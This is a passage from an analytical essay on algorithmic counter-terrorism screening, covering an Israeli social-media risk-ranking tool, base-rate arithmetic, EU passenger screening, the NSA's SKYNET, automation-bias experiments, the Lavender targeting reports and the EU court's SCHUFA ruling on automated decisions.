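DB still thought the tool worthwhile. If just one of the thousands of people agents approached would otherwise have attacked, he said, "then it is great", and he believed that people had become more careful about what they posted. Ramati replies that the agency could have telephoned 2,000 politically active young men at random with much the same effect. Nobody tried this, so he is guessing, but DB's argument doesn't rule it out, because random calls would spread fear of the agency just as well. That fear would also discourage harmless posts, and the risk of arrest was real. The Forward's *Israeli Social Media Monitoring Cuts Terror Attacks* cites an advocacy group's count of about 300 Palestinians arrested over Facebook posts in 2017.

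The agency could have checked the model without leaving any suspect alone. Attacks continued after January 2016, and its files should show each attacker's score the day before the attack. If most attackers were near the top of the list, that would be good evidence that the ranking worked, even if agents failed to act on it. If they were scattered through the 200,000, the ranking did not work. The agency has never published these scores.

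### Removing names from a list

Before 2016, an agent had to search through intelligence and decide for himself that a young man who had done nothing yet was dangerous enough to confront. With the tool, he started from a list of supposed attackers. BC described the main job as deciding "which of the people the tool was ranking were ranked high by mistake". Agents approved the people they thought were ranked correctly for a call, a referral or an arrest.

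Ramati calls this a division of moral labour, a term from political philosophy for how people leave some of their duties to institutions. For instance, people whose taxes fund shelters can get on with their lives without housing homeless people themselves. Critics such as the philosopher G. A. Cohen object that this makes it too easy to stop caring about injustice. Fleur Johns had already applied the idea to the designers and users of security software. In the Israeli case, the agents could leave the accusation to the software and take on the far more comfortable task of sparing a few people from it.

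The new task also meant that agents had to justify taking a name off the list, but not leaving it on. If a man who had been removed later stabbed somebody, everyone would know which agent had removed him. An agent who left a harmless man on the list would probably never find out. Cautious agents will therefore tend to leave names on the list, even if they privately think little of the model.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people feel less responsible when they act on advice from software. Ramati describes a study by Salatino and colleagues (2025) in which volunteers played drone operators deciding whether to attack in areas with civilians. They mostly followed the software's recommendation, and those who received a recommendation to attack felt less responsible for the outcome than people who made the same choice unaided. Ramati sees the same pattern in the Israeli army's later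 use of software to propose bombing targets in Gaza.

The evidence about the agency itself is thin. It comes from two retired men, and neither said that the tool had eased his conscience. BC was describing his workload. The thesis also offers less psychological reasons for the agency's enthusiasm, including that Argaman, Elia and Barbing all later worked for companies that sell similar products. But the agents' task changed regardless of how anyone felt. They kept the formal power to decide, but the people who had defined the pool, picked the training cases and set the score determined which names the agents saw.

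### What the military courts did

Prosecutors could not charge someone simply for having a high score, so they needed an offence, and incitement suited them well. Military law in the West Bank forbids any attempt to influence public opinion in a way that may harm public order. In Israel's civilian courts, prosecutors must show a real possibility that the words would affect somebody, but the military courts require only that the text is inciting by nature. A post with ten likes could therefore be enough.

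Nobody tested the surveillance in court. The Israeli Supreme Court had ruled in 1993 that the law requiring approval for wiretaps did not protect Palestinians in the territories, which left defence lawyers with little to argue. The agency also did not officially acknowledge the tool until 2018. The Jewish Press (2016) had repeated an Israeli television report about an algorithm that searched Facebook posts for inciting words, but the files that reached the judges contained only the posts and the defendant's statement.

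Almost all the cases ended in plea bargains while the defendants were in custody. The 104 indictments produced only seven reasoned decisions, six of them about bail. In those, the appeal court said judges should consider how strongly the posts called for violence, how many people had seen them and how much influence the writer had. By that standard, the case for detaining the agency's suspects was weak, because the agency had picked them partly for being obscure.

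The prosecution responded with an expert opinion the agency had written in February 2016, covering 156 attackers. Of these, 115 had used social media, and the agency had found "abnormal and extreme" statements on 73 of their profiles. The prosecution was in effect asking the court to detain people because they resembled attackers, although the charge was still incitement.

Judge Azmon, who heard the appeal in *Hamed*, was not persuaded. He pointed out that more than half of the attackers had written nothing extreme, and he warned against mistaking an association for a cause. He asked whether the authorities were like someone who searches for a lost coin under the lamp because the light is better there. He also wondered whether angry posts might release frustration that people would otherwise express in more dangerous ways.

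The opinion also failed to give a figure for people who wrote such things and never attacked anyone. Elia later said that half a million people had posted that they wanted to kill Jews. At most a few hundred of them were attackers, so an extreme post does very little to identify an attacker.

Azmon's ruling was the closest the tool came to an outside review, and the agency found a way around it. BC recalled that he and his colleagues understood the judges' difficulty but "did not care how they [the suspects] were arrested". After the ruling, when a court ordered a defendant's release, the prosecution asked for a delay so that the army could consider administrative detention, which is imprisonment without trial on secret evidence. In one case the appeal court upheld a man's release but postponed it for 72 hours in the same decision for this purpose.

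Palestinians almost never succeed in challenging administrative detention, and the army can renew it indefinitely. A prison sentence at least has an end date, so defence lawyers stopped asking for bail. Only five of the 104 defendants got bail, all before *Hamed*. The others served nine to twelve months under plea bargains or spent four to twelve months in administrative detention.

The authorities could also charge someone they had already detained. Haaretz's *The Facebook arrests* describes a man named Janazreh, who went on hunger strike to find out why Israel was holding him without trial. After 71 days he learned that he would be tried for incitement instead, and the indictment consisted of screenshots of his Facebook posts.

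## How often are the flagged people the wrong people?

The Israeli agency never told the court how many people write extreme posts but never attack anyone. Without a figure like that, nobody can work out a system's precision, which is the share of flagged people who belong to the group sought. In counter-terrorism, precision is usually low even when the software is rarely wrong about any one person, because terrorists are so rare.

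### The arithmetic

Calculating how often the flagged people are the wrong people requires three numbers, which Schneier set out in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006). The base rate is the share of the people screened who are terrorists. The detection rate is the share of terrorists the software flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags.

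Suppose 10 million people travel and 100 of them are planning an attack. The software flags 90% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore finds 90 attackers, but 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 travellers is about 10,000 people. Precision is 90 out of 10,090, or roughly 0.9%, which means 111 innocent people for every attacker. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

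precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker by *d*/*f*, which is 900 here. That is very strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 99,999, so they end up at about 1 to 111. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses odds to explain the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a tiny false-positive rate makes a flagged person almost certainly guilty. For half the flags in this example to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 innocent travellers.

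Some searches reach that standard. The same paper compares surveillance with searches of DNA databases, where the number of people searched multiplied by the false-positive rate is well below one. Such a search will probably produce no chance matches, so a match is strong evidence. In the travel example, the same multiplication gives 10,000.

### What a narrower pool changes

Now suppose an agency screens 200,000 people, of whom 200 are attackers. The software still finds 90% of them, but its false-positive rate is 1%, ten times worse than before. It flags 180 attackers and 1,998 innocent people, so precision is about 8%. This is nine times higher than before, even though the software is worse, because the base rate has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

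The higher false-positive rate is realistic because whoever picked the pool has already used the easy differences, such as age and place, and the people left resemble each other more. An innocent person in the pool is ten times as likely to be flagged as an innocent traveller in the first example, and the software cannot find any attacker outside the pool.

All of the gain comes from how somebody chose the pool before the software ran. If attackers are no more common in the pool than among travellers generally, the pool contains two attackers, and precision falls below 0.1%. The Israeli pool was about this size, but the figure of 200 attackers is an assumption.

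### What a passenger match proves

The European Commission's (2020) review of the PNR Directive reported that software flagged 0.25% of passengers in 2018 and 0.59% in 2019. After checking the flags, units passed 0.04% of passengers on to the police and other authorities in 2018 and 0.11% in 2019. They therefore rejected about 84% of flags in 2018 and 81% in 2019. The Court of Justice's figure of at least five in six (83%), from *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), is slightly too high for 2019.

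The European Data Protection Board (2021) applied the 2019 rates to 924 million air passengers and estimated that about 5.45 million people would be flagged in a year, with 1.02 million passed on. This estimate is rough because the passenger total came from 2018 and may include flights the system did not cover. The board blamed many of the false matches on missing birth dates, which airlines do not always collect. Without one, an officer may be unable to tell whether the passenger is the wanted person or someone with the same name.

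A match that survives review mostly shows that a passenger, or one of their documents, corresponds to an entry in a police database. It doesn't show that the person is a terrorist, because the databases also cover other serious crimes. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) contain the German government's answers to parliamentary questions, which give much more information about what happens after a flag than the EU averages do.

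| Germany | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from screening rules | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Wanted people whom officers met and identified | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Of these, people on arrest notices | 1,525 | 1,556 |

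In 2025, about 41% of cases remained after review, a much better rate than the EU's in 2019. But most of the unit's 76,204 referrals concerned objects, presumably things like stolen passports, and the government has not evaluated what the referrals led to. Arrest notices accounted for about 0.6% of the original cases, or one for every 114,000 passengers. Most of the other people identified were wanted for a check or discreet observation, or because the authorities were looking for their address. The government gave no separate figure for terrorism.

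Screening rules produced under 2% of the cases, so the known error rates apply almost entirely to list matching. The answers don't include how many of the rule-based cases survived review, so the public has no precision figure for the rules. Of the 83 rules in use in October 2025, the federal police had requested 53, customs 27 and the federal criminal police three, which suggests that most are about smuggling and border offences.

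Austria's early results were far worse than Germany's. According to the digital rights network EDRi, the Austrian unit had about 490 hits a day in the first months of 2019 and confirmed 51 matches in total, or very roughly one in a thousand. The software can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The Austrian system was new, and Austria may have used a stricter definition of "confirmed".

### SKYNET and the seven couriers

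Al-Qaida's leaders avoided phones and sent messages by courier, so the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a harder search, for people in Pakistan whose phones moved like a courier's. A leaked NSA slide deck, *SKYNET*, describes the experiment. The analysts had data on about 55 million phones and seven known examples, each a pairing of a phone number and a SIM card.

They trained a model on six of the seven couriers and a sample of ordinary phones, then checked whether it found the seventh. They repeated this until each courier had been left out once. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests. When they set the threshold so that it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the ordinary phones. Zweig, Wenzelburger and Krafft (2018), in *On Chances and Risks of Security Related Algorithmic Decision Making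 Systems*, calculated that this rate would wrongly flag about 99,000 of the 55 million people.

The analysts then added more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 people. Part of that improvement may be circular, because the analysts chose the new examples partly for their travel and then tested whether the model could recognise people by their travel. Zweig and colleagues also pointed out that the new examples were only suspects.

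These rates are also less certain than they look. The analysts measured false positives on 100,000 phones, so a rate of 0.008% means about eight phones, and chance alone could easily have made it four or fifteen. The detection rate is even less certain, because if a model finds four couriers out of seven, the 95% margin of error for its true detection rate runs from about 18% to 90%. The analysts also assumed that randomly chosen Pakistanis were not couriers. That is nearly always true, but any real courier the model flagged among them would have counted as a false positive.

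Precision depends on the number of couriers, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000, the better model would have found about 500 along with its 4,400 false positives, for a precision of 10%. If there were 100, precision would have been about 1%.

The analysts also counted how many of the 100 top-ranked phones the NSA was already monitoring. They found six, compared with an expected 0.13 for phones chosen at random, so the model had clearly detected something. But this count measures agreement with the agency's existing suspicions, including any that were wrong. The presentation, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), also labelled an Al Jazeera reporter as a member of a terrorist group because of his trips to Peshawar and Lahore, although a journalist who interviews militants has to travel much as their couriers do.

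The slides do not support press coverage that treated the output as a list of people to kill. They label the results preliminary, and a second deck, also titled *SKYNET*, lists the courier model among several analytics whose results went to analysts for sorting. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* noted that nobody outside the agency knows whether it later refined the model or threw it out. The 4,400 figure is a projection from an experiment, and there is no public count of people whom SKYNET harmed.

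### Why the errors are hard to measure

Of the three numbers, the false-positive rate is easy to estimate. Nearly everyone screened is innocent, so the rate is almost the same as the share of people flagged, which any agency can work out by counting its flags. The share flagged also limits precision. If one passenger in 100,000 were a terrorist, which is probably far too many, and a system flagged 0.59% of passengers, then at most 0.17% of those flagged would be terrorists, even if the system caught every terrorist.

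The detection rate is much harder to measure, because an agency learns about the attackers it missed only if they attack or someone catches them another way. Inspecting a random sample of unflagged people would work for drug smuggling, but if one person in 100,000 is an attacker, a sample of 10,000 would usually contain none.

It is just as hard to say what became of a flagged person. Suppose police question a man and he does nothing afterwards. He may have been harmless, or the visit may have scared him off, and the file looks the same in both cases. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, listed "recursive" problems of this general kind alongside the practical and statistical ones. An agency that wants to believe in its software can count the man as a success, and a critic can count him as a false positive. (Munk's title is no more a constant than the 111 above.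 Both ratios depend on the three inputs.)

Published evaluations often don't report how many of the flagged people are the wrong people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, found that major validation studies of pretrial risk tools typically report a statistic called AUC but rarely report precision, the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly, at the threshold officials use. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on how rare dangerous people are, so a model can have an excellent AUC and still be wrong about 99% of the people it flags.

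The Court of Justice faced the same gap when it reviewed passenger screening. It accepted that false positives and missed suspects limited the system's usefulness, but held that they did not make it unsuitable, because the Commission had shown that screening had already identified some dangerous passengers. The data protection board had found that evidence less convincing. It included 13 case studies without their full details, and at least one involved a fugitive flying in from outside the EU whom an ordinary border check would have caught anyway. Verfassungsblog pointed out that the Court never said how many false positives would be too many.

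### Which innocent people get flagged

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the same 10 million travellers fall into two equal groups with 50 attackers in each, and the software wrongly flags 0.19% of innocent people in the first group and 0.01% in the second. It still flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people in total, but about 9,500 of those innocent people belong to the first group. About 1 in 200 flagged people in the first group is an attacker, compared with about 1 in 12 in the second.

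Screening rules based on a destination can flag some groups more than others. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* warns that automated screening encodes assumptions that link personal traits to risk. List matching has a similar problem, since someone with a very common name will match more entries. Human reviewers can add to the problem. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* explains that the Court saw risks of discrimination in the manual review as well as in the software.

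Policing some groups more heavily than others also makes the data less informative, and can make predictions about the heavily policed groups worse. Suppose 60% of dangerous people have had some recorded contact with the police. In a lightly policed area, where 2% of harmless people have too, a recorded contact multiplies the odds that someone is dangerous by 30. In a heavily policed area, where 20% of harmless people have, it multiplies the odds by only three. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* argues that unequal surveillance therefore lowers the best precision any classifier can reach with those data.

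Europe's privacy rules make these differences hard to check. National authorities told the Commission that their systems block sensitive data such as ethnicity, so nobody could write a rule based on it. Units can still write rules based on a destination, and without the blocked data they can't count their own errors by ethnicity. The German answers give no breakdown by nationality either. The Commission found that four member states had not correctly written the ban on discriminatory criteria into national law.

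### The reply that a flag is only a cheap further look

Agencies answer that flagging the wrong people matters little, because a flag proves nothing and leads only to a closer look. The Commission argued that most passengers never match anything, that a person checks every match, and that passing on only a small share limits the intrusion. This is a good reply when the consequences of a flag are mildest. If an officer spent ten minutes on each of the 10,090 flags in the first example, the checks would take about 1,700 hours, or one officer's working year. That would be a small effort for finding 90 attackers, and most of the innocent travellers would never know they had been flagged.

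The same ratio means far more harm when the consequence is serious. If the authorities detained everyone flagged for three months, innocent people would together spend nearly 28 years in detention for each attacker caught. In the narrower pool, the total would still be almost three years. A second check before detention would help a lot, but only if it used new information. A check that cleared 95% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the attackers would raise precision from 0.9% to about 14%.

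So the reply depends on limits on what happens after someone is flagged, and those limits can fail. In Israel, high scores led to a year in prison for some young men. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that police don't normally get training in reading a model's confidence scores, which makes them more likely to act on false positives.

The most serious possible consequence of a wrong flag is a lethal strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considered it unlikely that the United States chose targets from SKYNET alone, and more likely that such analysis was one source among several. It raised the concern that the doubt in each source gets hidden in the process. Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the laws of war, says that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the US Defense Department's manual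 rejects this as a legal duty. A courier flag with a precision somewhere between 1% and 10% might justify looking more closely at a phone, but it falls far short of justifying a strike.

The public may be fairly tolerant of false positives with milder consequences. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reports an experiment in which people found false positives surprisingly acceptable in both travel settings it tested. That gives the agencies some support, though people may answer differently after a false positive has made them miss a flight.

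### Whether better models change the arithmetic

The formula applies to any model, however advanced, but a better model can improve the error rates that go into it. If the false-positive rate in the first example fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, precision would rise from 0.9% to about 8%, and at 0.001% it would be 47%.

The obstacle is more likely to be the data. If a thousand innocent people booked the same sort of trip as one attacker, no model can separate them using the bookings alone. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* and *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* both find that because attackers are so rare, only a small share of the people flagged are attackers, even when the system is accurate. Messages, payments or location records might separate the attacker from the rest, but using them would intrude much more on everyone's privacy. A language model could also read 10,000 flagged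 files far faster than officers can, which would make a second check with new information practical. Somebody would still have to test that check on known attackers, and there are few of them.

The 2025 travel study found that European courts and lawmakers have struggled to take base rates into account. It suggests that the EU's AI Act could be read as requiring companies to tell the agencies that use their systems how many false positives to expect. The officials who choose the threshold and decide whom to screen would then at least see the figure. They might still use a better model to screen more people. If the false-positive rate fell by a factor of ten and the agency screened 100 million people instead of 10 million, it would still wrongly flag about 10,000 people.

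## Does a human reviewer keep the decision in official hands?

Governments usually answer complaints about false positives by promising that an official will check each flag before anyone acts on it. EU law requires this check for flags on airline bookings. The conditions in which the official works mostly determine whether she makes the decision or only approves the software's.

### What a reviewer needs

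A reviewer first needs enough time. In a seven-hour day, an officer can review 42 flags at ten minutes each, or 1,260 at 20 seconds each. She rarely chooses the pace. Whoever sets the threshold for flagging determines how many flags arrive, and whoever sets the budget determines how many officers share them, so lowering the threshold without hiring more officers leaves less time for each review.

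The reviewer also needs information the software did not use, such as an old case file or a short interview with the passenger. She must be competent to judge the evidence, which includes knowing how often such flags are right. If she thinks nine in ten are right when only one in a hundred is, she will read ambiguous evidence as a sign of guilt, however careful she is.

Finally, the officer must have the legal power to reject a flag, and using it must not damage her career. The Israeli agents who took names off the agency's list had that power, but an agent could expect to be blamed if a man he had removed later attacked somebody. An agency can reduce that pressure by asking for written reasons whether an officer confirms or rejects a flag, and by not punishing reasonable decisions that turn out badly.

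When these conditions are missing, people tend to approve whatever the computer proposes. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites work by Wagner and others on officials who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else. It adds that people may also follow the computer to limit their own responsibility.

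Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and it can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. A reviewer who often disagrees with the software is therefore not necessarily a good one.

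### Experiments on people who receive advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a security task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After practising five times, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

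Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers after receiving advice 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much participants knew about AI and had used it. It was about 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

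The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer is not always a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The participants were also members of the public, though Horowitz and Kahn argued there was no reason to expect military staff to do the task differently.

Kahn and Horowitz later tested that assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from the earlier study. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The AI was right in about half of those trials, so the rates for the trials in which it was wrong are more useful. After adjusting for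 age, practice scores and other differences, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the advice was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggested that military training may explain the cadets' better judgement. Selection could also explain it, since West Point chooses its students, and so could timing, since the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public and well after chatbots had made AI errors familiar.

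Their finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials is doubtful. The researchers wrote that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they reported 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice (702 people did five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which makes 1,560). The 45% therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The result for wrong advice is more reliable, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer must have started with the right one.

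In both experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. In terrorism screening, the officer normally sees the software's flag first, because the flag is the reason for opening the file. The experiments may therefore understate how much a flag influences the officer. They also could not test what happens when the software fails to flag a real threat.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for a different failing, which they called selective adherence. Their participants judged a teacher's performance using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. People followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this second pattern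 when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. They thought a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made officials more alert.

The evidence that officials behave this way is therefore weak, but the possibility matters a great deal for counter-terrorism. Suppose a screening rule flags 100 innocent people from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and a reviewer clears 90 of the first group and 50 of the second. She has rejected 70% of the flags, which would look like vigorous oversight in an annual report, but five-sixths of the innocent people still under suspicion belong to the minority.

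Some of the influence that critics attribute to AI may be the influence of advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced an invented wartime choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite recommendation, and 28 of those 30 changed again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts, though the cadets' first answers evidently weren't very firm.

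None of these participants were security staff reviewing real flags. The closest were cadets, who mostly had only seconds to judge an invented case with nothing at stake.

### Feeling less responsible

A reviewer who feels that the software has already decided may look less carefully. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the drone experiment by Salatino and colleagues that Ramati cited, tested military cadets. In some trials an AI favoured attacking, and in others it favoured restraint. The cadets reported feeling less responsible with either version than when they decided alone. But an indirect measure of their agency, the sense of having caused something, rose in the morally difficult cases.

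The researchers then added time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). They gave 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch an attack. Participants rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 69.1 with AI advice and 75.2 without it, and it was slightly lower at 4 seconds than at 15.

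A drop of six points on a 200-point scale is small, and the participants still felt largely responsible. They rated their responsibility after seeing how the attack had turned out, which may have influenced their ratings. The only effect the researchers reported on decisions came from the type of scenario, so this experiment does not show that people who feel less responsible make worse decisions.

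*Split-Second Decisions*, another drone experiment with cadets and officers, included advice that was obviously wrong. Participants with an AI were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but giving them less time did not make this worse. That is surprising, because other research has found that time pressure matters. In a luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey, described by Salatino and colleagues, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. They did worse with less time, whether or not software helped them. They also agreed with many of the software's incorrect recommendations. Luggage screening is much closer to ordinary security work than a drone strike is, so an agency should probably give more weight to that result when it sets its officers' workload.

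### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Many specify "meaningful" oversight, but he found that none defined it. The documents generally call for reviewers to understand the algorithm, be able to override it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output.

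He argued that each of these works badly in practice. People who can override an algorithm often do so when it is right. Explanations can make them trust it more even when its recommendation is wrong. People told to consider everything still give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, often without noticing.

His larger objection is that legislators may approve a system they would otherwise reject if they believe a reviewer will catch its mistakes, and that the agency can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. In Green's example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The police chief and the companies behind the product blamed the investigators, who had been careless but had not chosen to buy the software. The chief had himself admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

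Green also discussed *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a score predicting reoffending, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argued that a score which never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does needs a better defence than the judge's freedom to ignore it. The same argument applies to any security agency that calls its software merely advisory. If the software doesn't change officers' decisions, the agency is wasting its money, and if it does, the agency should be able to show that the changes were improvements.

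The political argument is the stronger half of his case. It holds even if reviewers are fairly good at their jobs, because a good reviewer still cannot change the threshold or the training data. He would require agencies to justify a system in writing, with evidence that the planned review works, and to win public approval before using it. His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is less well supported for counter-terrorism, since much of his evidence concerns predicting what a defendant will do, which is harder than checking whether two records describe the same man.

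### Reviewers who did catch errors

Passenger screening offers some evidence that human reviewers do keep the decision. Officers in the EU's passenger units rejected most of the software's flags, so they were not approving everything. But most of their work was checking name matches, which is fairly easy, and the rejection rate doesn't measure how many correct flags they dismissed.

Better evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in the United States, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. The staff were handling real cases and did not know that anyone would later study the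 fault.

The staff also had information that many security reviewers lack. The score came from administrative records, but the staff had heard what the caller said, so they could notice when the complaint about a family with an alarming score was minor. The paper also cites earlier research in which people who expected to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. This suggests that recording who reviewed a flag, and asking some reviewers to explain their decisions, could improve the review as well as help to assign blame afterwards.

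Green accepts that design can help. For example, people do better if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. A counter-terrorism unit could do this by mixing flagged files with unflagged ones and not telling the officer which is which until they have given a view. It could also include invented cases with known answers and measure how many each reviewer gets right. Both methods take staff time, and the second works only if the invented cases are hard to recognise. But an agency that says its human review is effective ought to have such figures.

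He doubts that such measures can fully solve the problem, because agencies usually adopt software for tasks it does better or faster than people, and then ask those people to supervise it. This is a serious obstacle if the reviewer gets the same data as the software and a few seconds to look at them, but less of one if she contributes something the software does not have.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

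The most extreme account of such a review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants for assassination. His report, published in the sister publications +972 and Local Call (Fortune, 2024), relied on unnamed intelligence officers.

According to passages reproduced in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. It did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and said they usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the person was male.

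Abraham reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours. Confirming that a target was a man would have removed any women marked by mistake, but it would not have helped the reviewer distinguish militants from male civilians. By the officer's account, reviewers had too little time and too little independent information to check the system's choices, whatever their legal power.

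Lavender marked people. The Conversation explains that a separate system, Habsora, also known as the Gospel, proposed buildings and other sites to bomb. A third, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when someone Lavender had marked came home, often to his family. The claim about 20 seconds applies to Lavender's targets, not to the time officers spent reviewing a building that Habsora had proposed.

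The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In a statement on its website, the IDF added that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

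Much of this describes what the rules required, whereas Abraham's sources described what officers did. Even if an army orders independent checks, its staff may skip them when hundreds of names are waiting. The two sides also disagree about what the software was for.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably incorrect. Relying on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before the review, when a commander decided how much doubt to accept, and that commander is the official who should have to defend it. The reviewer would have had more time, but could still have been confirming targets under a standard that let many mistakes through.

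*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the defence institute RUSI, said that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggested the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which a quick check would be unlikely to expose. Records of how long each review took and how many names officers rejected would resolve much of the disagreement, but the military has not published them.

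### When a score counts as the decision

European law partly addresses human reviews that are only a formality. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having one company calculate a score and another company's employee act on it.

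The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). A bank had refused an applicant a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and said that it merely informed its customers and that the bank made the decision.

The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no remedy against the calculation that determined the result, and the bank could not have explained the formula because it did not have it. The Court in effect looked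 for the choice that determined the outcome and placed legal duties on whoever made it.

If this reasoning were applied to security, an agency that followed its software in 99 cases out of 100 could no longer rely on the officer who clicked "confirm" to show that a human made the decision. But when police and other authorities process data to prevent or investigate crime, they are covered by the Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. The directive contains a similar ban on purely automated decisions, so a court could borrow the *SCHUFA* reasoning. However, the directive also lets national law authorise such decisions if there are safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

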